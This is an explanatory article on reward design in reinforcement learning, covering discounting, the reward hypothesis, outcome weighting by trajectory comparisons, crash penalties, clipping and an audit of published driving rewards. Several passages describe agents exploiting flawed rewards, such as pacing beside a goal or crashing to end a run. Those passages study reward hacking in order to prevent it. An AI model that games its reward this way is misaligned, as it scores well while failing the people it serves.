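# Reward design in reinforcement learning for tasks that come without a reward

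## What a reward function is and why most tasks do not supply one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and it may depend on the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. Most researchers in the field take this rule as given and study how to maximise the reward efficiently. Reward design is the earlier problem of writing or otherwise obtaining a rule for a task that comes without one, so that an agent that maximises the reward does what a person wants done.

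### The basic notions in one small grid

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The grid is four cells wide and three high. One cell is a wall, one holds a goal and one holds a fire. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and a run ends when it enters the goal or the fire. The state is the cell the agent is in, and the actions are the four moves. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The usual reward function assigns +1 to entering the goal, −1 to entering the fire and 0 to every other step.

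The agent's target is the return, which is the sum of rewards over a trajectory. Designers usually discount that sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ for each step it lies in the future. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and is five moves away, and γ is 0.9. The direct route has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, while a route that wastes two moves has a return of 0.9⁶, about 0.53. The agent therefore learns to take the shorter route, even without a separate reward for speed. The discount factor can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose there is a coin worth 0.1 beside the start, and taking it ends the run. At γ = 0.9 the goal is still the better choice, but at γ = 0.5 the goal is worth only about 0.06 from the start, so the agent should take the coin.

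Even in this grid, the designer has to decide which outcomes to reward or penalise. If the designer keeps the +1 but drops the −1, an agent that walks into the fire gets the same return, zero, as one that stands in the corner forever. Abel and colleagues use this comparison to show that "reach the goal quickly" is an incomplete description of a task, because it identifies the best behaviour but does not rank the failures.

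The grid's reward is sparse because it is the same almost everywhere and changes only on rare events such as success. A dense reward varies at most steps. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a hiker looking for a stream, with a reward that rises as the hiker gets closer to the water. Sorg notes in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) that in chess, a reward for winning and a punishment for losing match the designer's aim exactly, but give the agent no guidance until the game is over. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen comes sooner, but it rewards something the designer never wanted for its own sake.

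### Who supplies the number

Board games are the easy case because their rules define a result. The Go program AlphaGo learned from a reward of 0 on every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Mathewson, in *The Reward Problem* (2024), adds that even this reward required choosing a rule set. Go rule sets disagree in rare cases about the result of a finished game, so the programmers adopted the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score any game.

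Driving has no such rules. Sorg starts with the obvious reward, which punishes crashing and rewards arriving, and then asks about speeding, driving on the shoulder and changing lanes too often. An agent with the obvious reward may well drive on the shoulder, since nothing in its reward counts against that, and the designer discovers the omission by watching. A robot that tidies a room presents a smaller version of the same problem, because somebody has to decide how many points to deduct for a scuffed wall compared with a dropped fork. And when a program answers a question, the person asking may be better or worse informed, but there is no number until someone grades the answer or builds a machine that does.

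Textbooks nevertheless show the reward coming from the environment, together with the next state. This convention lets several agents compete on the same environment under one fixed standard, but it obscures the fact that people write the reward. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the reward grows with the time the pole stays up because people wrote that rule into the environment's code. Mathewson argues that researchers could work this way because they had also built the environments, and adds, "But, we do not program the world."

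Sorg therefore places the source of reward inside the machine. A robot's learning program is only one of its parts. The designer also builds the sensors and the code that turns their readings into a reward. External critics that send a suitable signal are rare, and even when one exists, the designer chooses to treat its signal as reward.

### The designer's measure and the agent's reward

If the designer chooses the reward, it need not be a copy of what the designer cares about. Singh, Lewis and Barto formalized this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), using evolution as their model. A fitness function scores the whole history of an agent's life, while a separate reward function drives the agent's learning during that life. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness across the environments the agent might face.

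Their main demonstration is the Hungry-Thirsty domain, a grid that other researchers later gave to experts as an exercise in reward writing. Barriers split its 36 cells into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and both locations stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating removes hunger for a single step. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so after ten steps on average. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness goes up by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not add to it.

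The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. Singh and colleagues limited the possible rewards to rules that depend only on hunger and thirst, and tried 3,240 of them. The best one looked like this:

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
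| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most, because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. Quenching thirst raises the reward by 0.04 per step, although it doesn't count toward the designer's measure. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included some penalty for thirst, and performance peaked sharply when that penalty was 0.04. When the penalty was too large, the agents stayed hydrated but did not eat often enough.

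A learner with unlimited time and computing power would not need the 0.04. It would work out that water makes eating possible and drink for that reason alone. The actual learner has to discover a long chain of steps from scratch, and a small reward halfway along shortens the search. Consistent with this, reward functions that gave a positive reward for being fed and exactly zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because they had no negative values. The agent's table of estimates starts near zero, so a small negative reward for hunger soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it has not, which leads it to explore.

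Because the extra reward makes up for a weakness in the learner, the best reward function changes when the learner's circumstances change. Sorg shows this with a grid in which an agent can eat worms where it finds them, for 0.04 points each, or carry them to another corner and catch fish worth 1 point. Fishing earns far more points but takes much longer to learn. When agents lived for up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function led them to eat worms. When they lived for 26,000 steps or more, the best one led them to fish, even though the designer's values for worms and fish had not changed.

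The reward can also come long before any success. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe another grid in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in which food sits in boxes that the agent must open. In one condition, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards penalised hunger less while a box was half open. Agents with that reward practised opening boxes during those first 10,000 steps, when their fitness could not rise above zero, and were ready when the food appeared. Rewards of this kind are closely related to the exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching something new.

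These toy worlds are small enough for an exhaustive search, and there is no reason to expect a thirst penalty of 0.04 to be meaningful elsewhere. But the separation they illustrate applies to every learner anyone can build, because all of them have limits.

### The reward design problem

With a designer in the place of evolution, the problem reads as follows. Let M be the task metric, the measure by which the designer judges the trained behaviour. Let R be the set of reward functions under consideration, and let π(r) be the policy that a given agent learns from reward r in a given environment. The designer looks for

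r* = argmax over r in R of E[ M(τ) ], where τ is a trajectory of π(r).

In words: choose the reward whose trained policy scores best on the task metric. (Singh and colleagues scored the whole lifetime, early blunders included. A designer who trains in simulation and deploys only the finished policy can ignore the blunders.)

The formula depends on the agent as well as the task, so a reward that suits one learning algorithm or training budget may fail with another. Because r* is the best candidate in R, it can never do worse than the metric if R includes the metric itself, written as a reward. This guarantee only helps a designer who finds r*, and evaluating a single candidate means training an agent from scratch, usually several times. Singh and colleagues could do this thousands of times in an environment of 36 cells, but nobody can do it with a large robot.

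The formula also assumes that M is given. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, even though they plainly don't in the driving example just before. If M is vague, the search has no definite objective. Reward hacking can occur even with a clear M, because if r differs from M, the agent may find behaviour that scores high on r but low on M.

### What a reward can express

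All of this assumes that a suitable reward exists. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis is false as stated for the reward functions that practitioners use, which depend only on the current step, and a very small example shows why.

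An agent moves between two rooms, left and right, and each room has two buttons. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that every press, of either button, sends the agent to the other room. The designer will accept any policy that presses different buttons in the two rooms: 1 on the left and 2 on the right, or 2 on the left and 1 on the right. Pressing the same number in both rooms is unacceptable. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or". The designer has four numbers to set, one for each button in each room. If the agent starts on the left, presses a there and presses b on the right, its return is

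V(a,b) = [ r(left,a) + γ·r(right,b) ] / (1 − γ²).

Each return is one term for the left room plus one for the right, and so, whatever the four numbers are,

V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).

The two acceptable policies together earn as much as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both earn more than each unacceptable policy. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones are too. Abel and colleagues, who devised the example, show that changing the transitions or discount factor does not make a suitable reward possible. The same problem arises in a more natural task, where an agent on a grid must always move in one direction but the designer doesn't mind which. No reward on grid positions and moves can single out the policies that do this.

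Both cases lack memory. If the state also records the last button pressed, a reward of +1 for pressing the other one works. An inexpressible task is often a sign that the state leaves something out, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest testing for this. Their algorithm takes a finite environment and a set of acceptable policies. It lists the near misses, which are policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, then solves a linear program for rewards under which the acceptable policies all perform equally well and every near miss does worse. It returns such a reward or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the input.

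Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably stranger than the tasks people have in mind, so the exact shares mean little for practice. The algorithm also needs a complete description of the environment, which designers seldom have outside simulations. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

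Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked the question the other way round and worked out what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to exist. They start from preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, if only to be indifferent between them.
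- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does when each comes with the same chance of getting chocolate instead.
- Continuity: for a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

These four already guarantee a number for every history, its utility u. They also guarantee a reward of sorts, namely the change in utility at each step, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. To get a reward that depends on the current step alone, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Take a step t and two possible continuations, A and B. Putting t in front of both must multiply the gap between them by a fixed factor that depends only on t:

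u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [ u(A) − u(B) ], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a reward r and a discount γ, both functions of a single step, such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h) for every step t and history h. The preferences therefore determine the discount factor, which may differ from step to step. They have also formalised the theorem in the proof language Lean.

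The two rooms violate the fifth condition. The designer prefers button 2 on the right after button 1 on the left, but this preference reverses after button 2 on the left. The condition fails because multiplying a gap by a nonnegative factor cannot reverse its sign.

Some ordinary goals, such as avoiding risk, also break the conditions. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1, and the designer heavily penalises variation in the total. The best choice is the opposite of the random number, which the agent can make only if the state records that number. Adding it to the state fixes the problem. Goals with hard limits on averages are harder to fix. For example, a fleet may need to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average energy use under a cap. A plan that makes more deliveries but breaks the cap ranks below one that makes fewer and respects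 it. If each plan is mixed half and half with a third that uses very little energy, both mixtures may stay under the cap, and the mixture with more deliveries then ranks higher. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained goals can also violate continuity.

A designer whose preferences meet the five conditions knows that a reward exists but still has to find its values. For an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, continuity implies that some exchange rate between lateness and crash risk is right, but someone has to specify it. These theorems also do not cover learning. They concern which policies a reward ranks highest, but the problem in the Hungry-Thirsty grid was whether a limited agent would ever find a good policy.

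### The order of decisions

The designer first defines a task metric that a person or a program can apply to a finished trajectory, because without one nobody can tell a good reward from a bad one. This includes deciding what counts as failure, which failures are worse, and how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another. If the metric depends on something missing from the state, such as the last action or the energy already spent, the designer should add it to the state before working on the reward.

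The designer is then ready to choose a reward, and the first candidate is the metric itself. It often works if an untrained agent sometimes succeeds by luck. If that almost never happens, the designer can write a denser reward by hand, add rewards for intermediate steps, use failed attempts as examples of how to reach other goals, or reward exploration. If the metric exists only as people's judgement, the reward has to come from their behaviour, their evaluations, or a language model that stands in for them. Most of these methods can reward the agent for something other than what the designer wants. It is therefore worth testing the candidate before the expensive training run and scoring the trained agent on the metric afterwards, since an agent that has learned to exploit its reward will score well on that reward even if it does badly on the metric.

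## Writing a reward function by hand

Most tasks have several objectives. A taxi passenger wants to arrive quickly, cheaply and unhurt, and the designer must combine these into one number per step. Most practitioners write down a few terms and adjust them until the trained agent looks right. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a more orderly procedure for people without training in the field. The designer identifies the objectives, finds a measurable outcome for each, and then sets the weights. Shi and Knox prove guarantees for parts of the procedure but have not tested it on users.

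### From objectives to outcomes

The designer lists every objective that comes to mind and asks why each one matters. The answer is often a more basic objective, so the designer keeps asking until the basic objectives cover the original list. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and construction matters because it saves time. Avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes both save money. Driving safely and smoothly reduces collisions and passenger discomfort.

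These questions keep the designer from rewarding a means when only the end matters. An agent rewarded for avoiding traffic will take an hour's detour around a ten-minute jam. If it is rewarded for saving time instead, it has to learn whether the detour is faster. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, reduces the advice to one rule: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

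Each basic objective then needs a measure. Time and money are easy to measure. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and for discomfort, a satisfaction score from the passenger. If an objective has no measure, they advise breaking it into parts that do. If the outcome can't be observed during training, the designer can measure one of its causes instead. If the agent could game a measure, the designer can add several different ones, so that the easiest way to satisfy them all is to do what the designer wanted. These substitutes need care, because peak acceleration, for example, penalizes a car for braking hard to avoid a cyclist but barely changes when the car slowly scrapes a parked van.

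By this stage the list usually contains overlaps. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both penalize damage to the car itself, so the reward counts that damage twice. The designer can't delete either term, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues solve this by splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last part.

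Shi and Knox turn this pruning into a computation. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each outcome to the outcomes it causes, and assigns each outcome a measurement cost. An outcome is covered if the designer measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Suppose speed and following distance cause collisions, and collisions cause repair bills. Measuring collisions also covers repair bills, while measuring speed and following distance covers all four. To cover the outcomes that matter at the lowest total cost, the designer measures the lowest-cost set of outcomes that blocks every path to them from the root causes. A standard network-flow algorithm finds this set in polynomial time.

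The result can only be as good as the graph. Real collisions also depend on ice and on other drivers, so speed and distance alone don't determine whether one happens. Replacing collisions with speed is also in tension with the first step, because the designer is again prescribing how to drive. Using the outcome itself is safer when it is practical to measure.

### Adding the outcomes up

The designer now combines the remaining outcomes x₁ to xₙ in a weighted sum:

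R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The agent receives a reward at every step, so each outcome needs a per-step version that adds up to the right total over the trajectory. For time, the designer can subtract 1 from the reward at each step. Peak acceleration is harder because it is a maximum rather than a sum. The designer can store the highest acceleration so far in the state and subtract only the increases in it, which add up to the final peak.

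A weighted sum can also be the wrong way to combine outcomes. If success means arriving without a collision, a car that arrives after hitting someone should not get partial credit for arriving. The usual fix is to treat the combination as a single outcome, with a value of 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Knox recommends trying "stubbornly" to make a linear form work, and the method for setting the weights depends on having a linear form.

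### Setting the weights by comparing trajectories

Few people can say what weight a minute should have against a dollar, but most can choose between two trips. Suppose one trip takes 20 minutes and costs $10, and another takes 30 minutes and costs $6. Let w₁ be the value of saving a minute and w₂ the value of saving a dollar. Someone who picks the faster trip values ten minutes at no less than four dollars:

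10w₁ ≥ 4w₂, so w₁/w₂ ≥ 0.4.

If a person would pay $4 to save ten minutes, the ratio is at least 0.4. If they would not pay $8, it is at most 0.8. A sensible next question is whether they would pay $6.

The same thing happens with more outcomes. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the weights must satisfy

w · (x(A) − x(B)) ≥ 0,

where x(A) and x(B) list the outcomes of the two trajectories. Geometrically, the possible weights fill a region with one dimension per outcome. Each answer cuts the region with a flat plane and discards everything on one side. Only the direction of the weights matters, because doubling all of them leaves every ranking as it was.

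Shi and Knox use existing algorithms that place each cut through a centre of the remaining region, so that either answer removes a good share of it. The number of questions then grows in proportion to n log κ, with κ = nR/ε, where n is the number of outcomes, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With five outcomes, a region of size 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, κ is 500 and n log₂ κ is about 45. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so 45 is only a rough guide to the number of questions.

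The algorithm generates pairs of trajectories and asks the person which one in each pair they prefer. Each question divides the set of weights consistent with the earlier answers, so either reply is possible and the replies can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the procedure cannot detect a mistake. If someone misreads a question, their true weights may be discarded, and no later answer will restore them. A designer would do well to repeat a few questions in different words.

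Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) came closest to a test in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They also learned weights from imagined trajectories, in three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdowns, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling cars on a highway. A language model chose the outcomes, and each pair of trajectories differed in at most two of them. The researchers scored the finished reward by how closely its ranking of real trajectories matched a known reward's ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

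In an insulin task that put health risks first, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the aims scored 0.27. When a language model used the same description to answer comparisons, the resulting reward scored 0.85. Writing the reward directly did better in one of the traffic tasks. All the answers came from a known reward or a language model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say a user study is still needed. People may struggle to judge physically impossible trajectories.

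In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. They worked from 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and they could see the return that their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other group. With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). The work was slow for both groups, with an average of 44 changes to the weights in the group with the score and 50 in the group without it. This is a good reason to let an algorithm choose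 the comparisons.

### Rewarding progress in a grid

Comparisons apply to whole trajectories, but the designer writes the reward one step at a time. The designer can easily pick numbers that look sensible for each step but add up to an absurd total.

Knox illustrates this with a grid in which the agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. One candidate reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Another is +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Suppose the agent starts five cells away, a run lasts at most 100 steps, and there is no discounting.

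| Behaviour | Return at −1 per step | Return at +1 per step towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal in 5 steps | −5 | 5 |
| Takes one step back on the way, 7 steps in all | −7 | 6 |
| Walks to the cell beside the goal, then back and forth until time runs out | −100 | 52 |

The second reward doesn't penalize stepping back, so the agent can step back and earn another point for returning. Because each round trip adds 1 to the total, the best policy delays reaching the goal for as long as possible. Without a time limit, the agent would never need to reach it.

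Discounting does not help much. At γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal returns 4.9, while walking back and forth forever returns about 52. An agent beside the goal does better by finishing only if γ + γ² is less than 1, so γ must be below about 0.62. An agent that short-sighted would be useless for most tasks. Subtracting 1 for each step away would remove the gain from going back and forth, and this is the idea behind safe forms of reward shaping.

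Knox considers a third reward that gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other. It produces the right behaviour in this grid, but the designer has to know in advance which moves lead to the goal. If the goal moves, or the designer has overlooked a shortcut, the reward penalises the correct route. A flat −1 per step avoids this problem, and its return is simply the negative of the time taken. If a win gives 1 and everything else gives 0, the expected return is the probability of winning. Knox advises designers to look for returns they can interpret like this, because mistakes are easier to spot.

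### How large a penalty a crash needs

An aligned reward function has to rank both trajectories and gambles between them the way the people concerned would. Many reward functions rank the trajectories correctly but are badly wrong about the gambles.

Take a car whose designer assigns 10 to a successful drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. The order is correct. Now suppose the trained policy succeeds on 90% of drives and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected return is

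0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

Staying parked returns 0, so under this reward it is better to drive, although hardly anyone would get into that car. The two options are equal at the crash rate p for which

10(1 − p) − 50p = 0, so p = 10/60 = 1/6.

This is the indifference point. The reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one drive in six. To find a better penalty C, the designer can choose an acceptable crash rate first and solve the equation the other way:

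C = 10 × (1 − p)/p.

For one crash in 10,000 drives, the penalty C is 10 × 9,999 = 99,990. The ratio of the penalty to the prize is the number of successful drives that make up for one crash. It was 5 in the original reward, and it has to be 9,999 here. A designer who picks round numbers by feel is unlikely to choose a ratio close to that.

### How the end of a run affects the reward

Reaching a goal or crashing usually ends the run, and the agent then collects no further reward, so the sign of the per-step reward matters. If it is positive, a longer run collects more reward, and the agent learns to avoid anything that ends the run. If it is negative, the agent learns to end the run as soon as it can, and crashing may be the quickest way.

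Suppose the car receives a reward of −1 per step and −50 for a crash, and the destination is 100 steps away. Driving there gives a return of −100, while crashing at once gives about −50, so crashing is the better policy under this reward. To prevent this, the crash penalty has to exceed the total step penalties on the longest drive the car might face.

Adding a constant to every reward can cause the same trouble, although multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policies are best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step in a task with a goal makes it best to avoid the goal. Adding a constant is harmless only if all the trajectories available from a given state have the same length, since each then gains the same amount.

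Experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) show this happening in agents trained on rewards from an imitation algorithm. When those rewards were always positive, the agents ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Always-negative rewards worked well in two environments where finishing the task was the only way to end a run. In a third, GoToDoor, they led to shorter runs but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of three-state tasks for catching this bias. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or leave early through the third, but each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always leaves early will do very well on the −1 task and fail the +1 task.

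A constant bonus for each step can suit a task where the agent has to keep going, such as a robot staying on its feet, but it could ruin a task whose point is to finish. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for training humanoid robots to move, uses such a bonus to discourage the robot from ending runs early. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) suggests also tuning the value of the final state, lowering it when per-step rewards are positive and the agent should avoid the end, and raising it when they are negative and the agent should get there quickly.

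Designers should also distinguish a real ending from a time limit that exists only to keep training manageable. A crash ends the task, so no future reward should be counted after it. When a time limit stops a run halfway down the road, Knox advises that the learning algorithm still count the estimated future reward from that point. Otherwise it treats running out of time as if the task had ended.

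### Choosing the discount factor

A discount factor of 0.99 looks close to 1, but its effect depends on how long a step lasts. Programs for autonomous driving often act every tenth of a second. A reward keeps a tenth of its weight after k steps, where

0.99ᵏ = 0.1, so k = ln 0.1 / ln 0.99 ≈ 229.

At 0.1 seconds per step this is 22.9 seconds. Knox recommends doing this calculation for any discount factor before using it.

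| Discount factor | Time until a tenth of the weight remains | Weight of a reward one minute away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 22.9 seconds | 0.0024 |
| 0.999 | 230 seconds | 0.55 |

Even the penalty of 99,990 shrinks to about 240 if the crash is a minute away and the discount factor is 0.99. An action that earned 250 now and caused that crash would still gain more than it lost.

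Two of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined show how much the step length affects how far ahead an agent looks. One used a discount factor of 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so its penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian counted as only about 10 if the collision was 2.2 seconds away. A car at 60 km/h covers about 36 metres in that time. The other used a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.4 seconds, so a penalty was discounted that much only if it was about 92 seconds away. If a designer makes the steps four times as long and wants the agent to look equally far ahead in seconds, the discount factor should be raised to the fourth power, so 0.99 becomes about 0.96.

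Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor from the learning algorithm's. For tasks that end, he recommends a task discount factor of 1, meaning no discounting, because people don't discount outcomes exponentially when they evaluate them and an undiscounted return is easier to read. The algorithm can still use a lower value such as 0.99 to make learning more stable, but it then optimises something slightly different from the task, so the designer should score the finished policy without the discount. The recommendation doesn't extend to tasks that never end, because discounting keeps their returns finite.

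Without a discount, a single reward of +1 at the goal no longer favours shorter routes, because every route that reaches the goal returns 1. A designer who cares about speed therefore has to add a penalty for each time step.

### How clipping can erase a penalty

The learning software may change the reward before the agent receives it, often by clipping it to a fixed range such as −1 to 1. In Knox's example, a car earns 1 for arriving and loses 1,000,000 for a collision. After clipping, a collision loses it only 1. If staying parked is worth 0, the crash rate at which driving and parking are equally good rises from about one in a million drives to one in two. The designer's code still contains the large penalty, so somebody who reads only the reward function will miss the problem.

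Clipping became common through work on Atari video games, whose scores differ enormously in size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that DQN, an early system that learned many of these games with the same settings, needed rewards of similar size because large errors produce large, damaging updates to a neural network. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but it counts as 1 after clipping. An agent in a game with large scores then learns to collect rewards as often as possible, regardless of their size. This was a good rule of thumb for Atari, but the paper notes that it does not generalize to other domains.

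Clipping can also give small penalties too much weight, as in the game Pitfall. Its penalties are common and can be as small as 1 point, while its treasures are rare and worth 2,000 to 5,000. Clipping makes a penalty and a treasure equal in size, so an agent does best by avoiding small penalties and never finds the treasure. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced a method for games with rare rewards, instead multiplied Pitfall's rewards by 0.001, which keeps their proportions.

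Scaling by a constant is therefore safer, but it does not make a difficult reward easy to learn from. If the designer scales a crash from −99,990 to −1, a successful drive is worth 0.0001, which may have little effect on learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art for this kind of problem. It normalises the returns that the network is learning to predict, using a running estimate of their mean and spread. Each time the estimate changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. The size of the returns then interferes less with learning, and the objective does not change.

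### What the published driving rewards contain

Knox and colleagues used calculations like these to audit published research. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and reconstructed ten of the rewards in detail. They had to write to the researchers for much of the information. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a flaw, but failing any of the last three is only a warning.

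| Check | Question for the designer | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward guide behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, without a known safe method? | 13 of 19 clearly included shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Wrong preferences | Does a trajectory that everyone considers worse get a higher return? | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | Does the indifference point accept too much risk? | 9 of 9 |
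| 4. Loopholes | Does the reward encourage the bad behaviour seen in trained agents? | No catastrophic cases, one milder case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something that matters? | 10 of 10, by the researchers' own judgement |
| 6. Redundant outcomes | Do two terms measure the same thing? | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent did well? | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
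| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the discount factor, step length, ending rules or part of the reward? | 9 of 10 |

The shaped rewards encouraged habits such as staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a driver from giving room to an erratic pedestrian. A milder problem occurred in a racing game, where the cars failed to take the best line because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

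For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Collisions were possible in nine of the ten tasks, and in seven of those the car that crashed had the higher return. One example is the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress, plus a little for speed, and deducts at most 0.00002 for collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane. In their reconstruction of a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway returns 501, staying parked returns 0 and completing the drive returns 1,003.

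This reward discourages crashing once the car is moving, because a crash forfeits the second half of the route. But it wrongly favors setting out and crashing halfway over not setting out at all, because half a journey is worth 500 points and the crash takes away only about 2.

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk they would accept. Let S, I and X be the returns of a successful drive, an idle car and a drive that crashes halfway. The crash rate at the indifference point is

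p = (S − I)/(S − X).

At that rate there are (1 − p)/p successful drives for each crash, and the crashed drive covers half a route. The distance per collision is therefore

((1 − p)/p + 0.5) × route length.

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gave +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. A crossing of four seconds returns 0.8, a crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1. Driving and waiting therefore have the same expected return when the collision probability p is 1.8/10.9, or 0.165, almost the same as the one in six of the earlier example. The route is about 20 metres long, so driving has the higher expected return if the car averages more than 0.11 kilometres per collision. The corresponding figure for the other reward, for driving through crowds, was 1.02 kilometres.

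Human drivers crash far less often. Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. This gives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision for drunk teenagers, compared with about 75,000 for sober ones. Even under the stricter reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers would be acceptable.

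The exact distances depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used, and the human figures count only collisions reported to the police. None of this is likely to explain a 2,000-fold gap. The rewards come from research prototypes from 2017 to 2020, so they don't show what companies use in cars today.

Such small penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty is very large, it may learn to stay parked and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but they don't think the reward should misstate how bad a crash is. A designer can keep the final reward accurate by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

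### Different stakeholders and outcomes nobody can measure

The procedure assumes that somebody can make the comparisons. For a car, the people with a stake include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, the manufacturer and the regulator. Their interests conflict, and driving customs differ between regions. Knox and colleagues suggest that the designer may need a separate reward for each setting, or one reward that takes the setting as an input.

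Comparisons alone can't resolve these conflicts. If a passenger answers half of Shi and Knox's questions and a cyclist answers the other half, the resulting weights may suit neither person. The method never produces contradictory answers, so it will return those weights without any sign of disagreement. Someone has to decide whose answers count, and for how much, before the questions begin.

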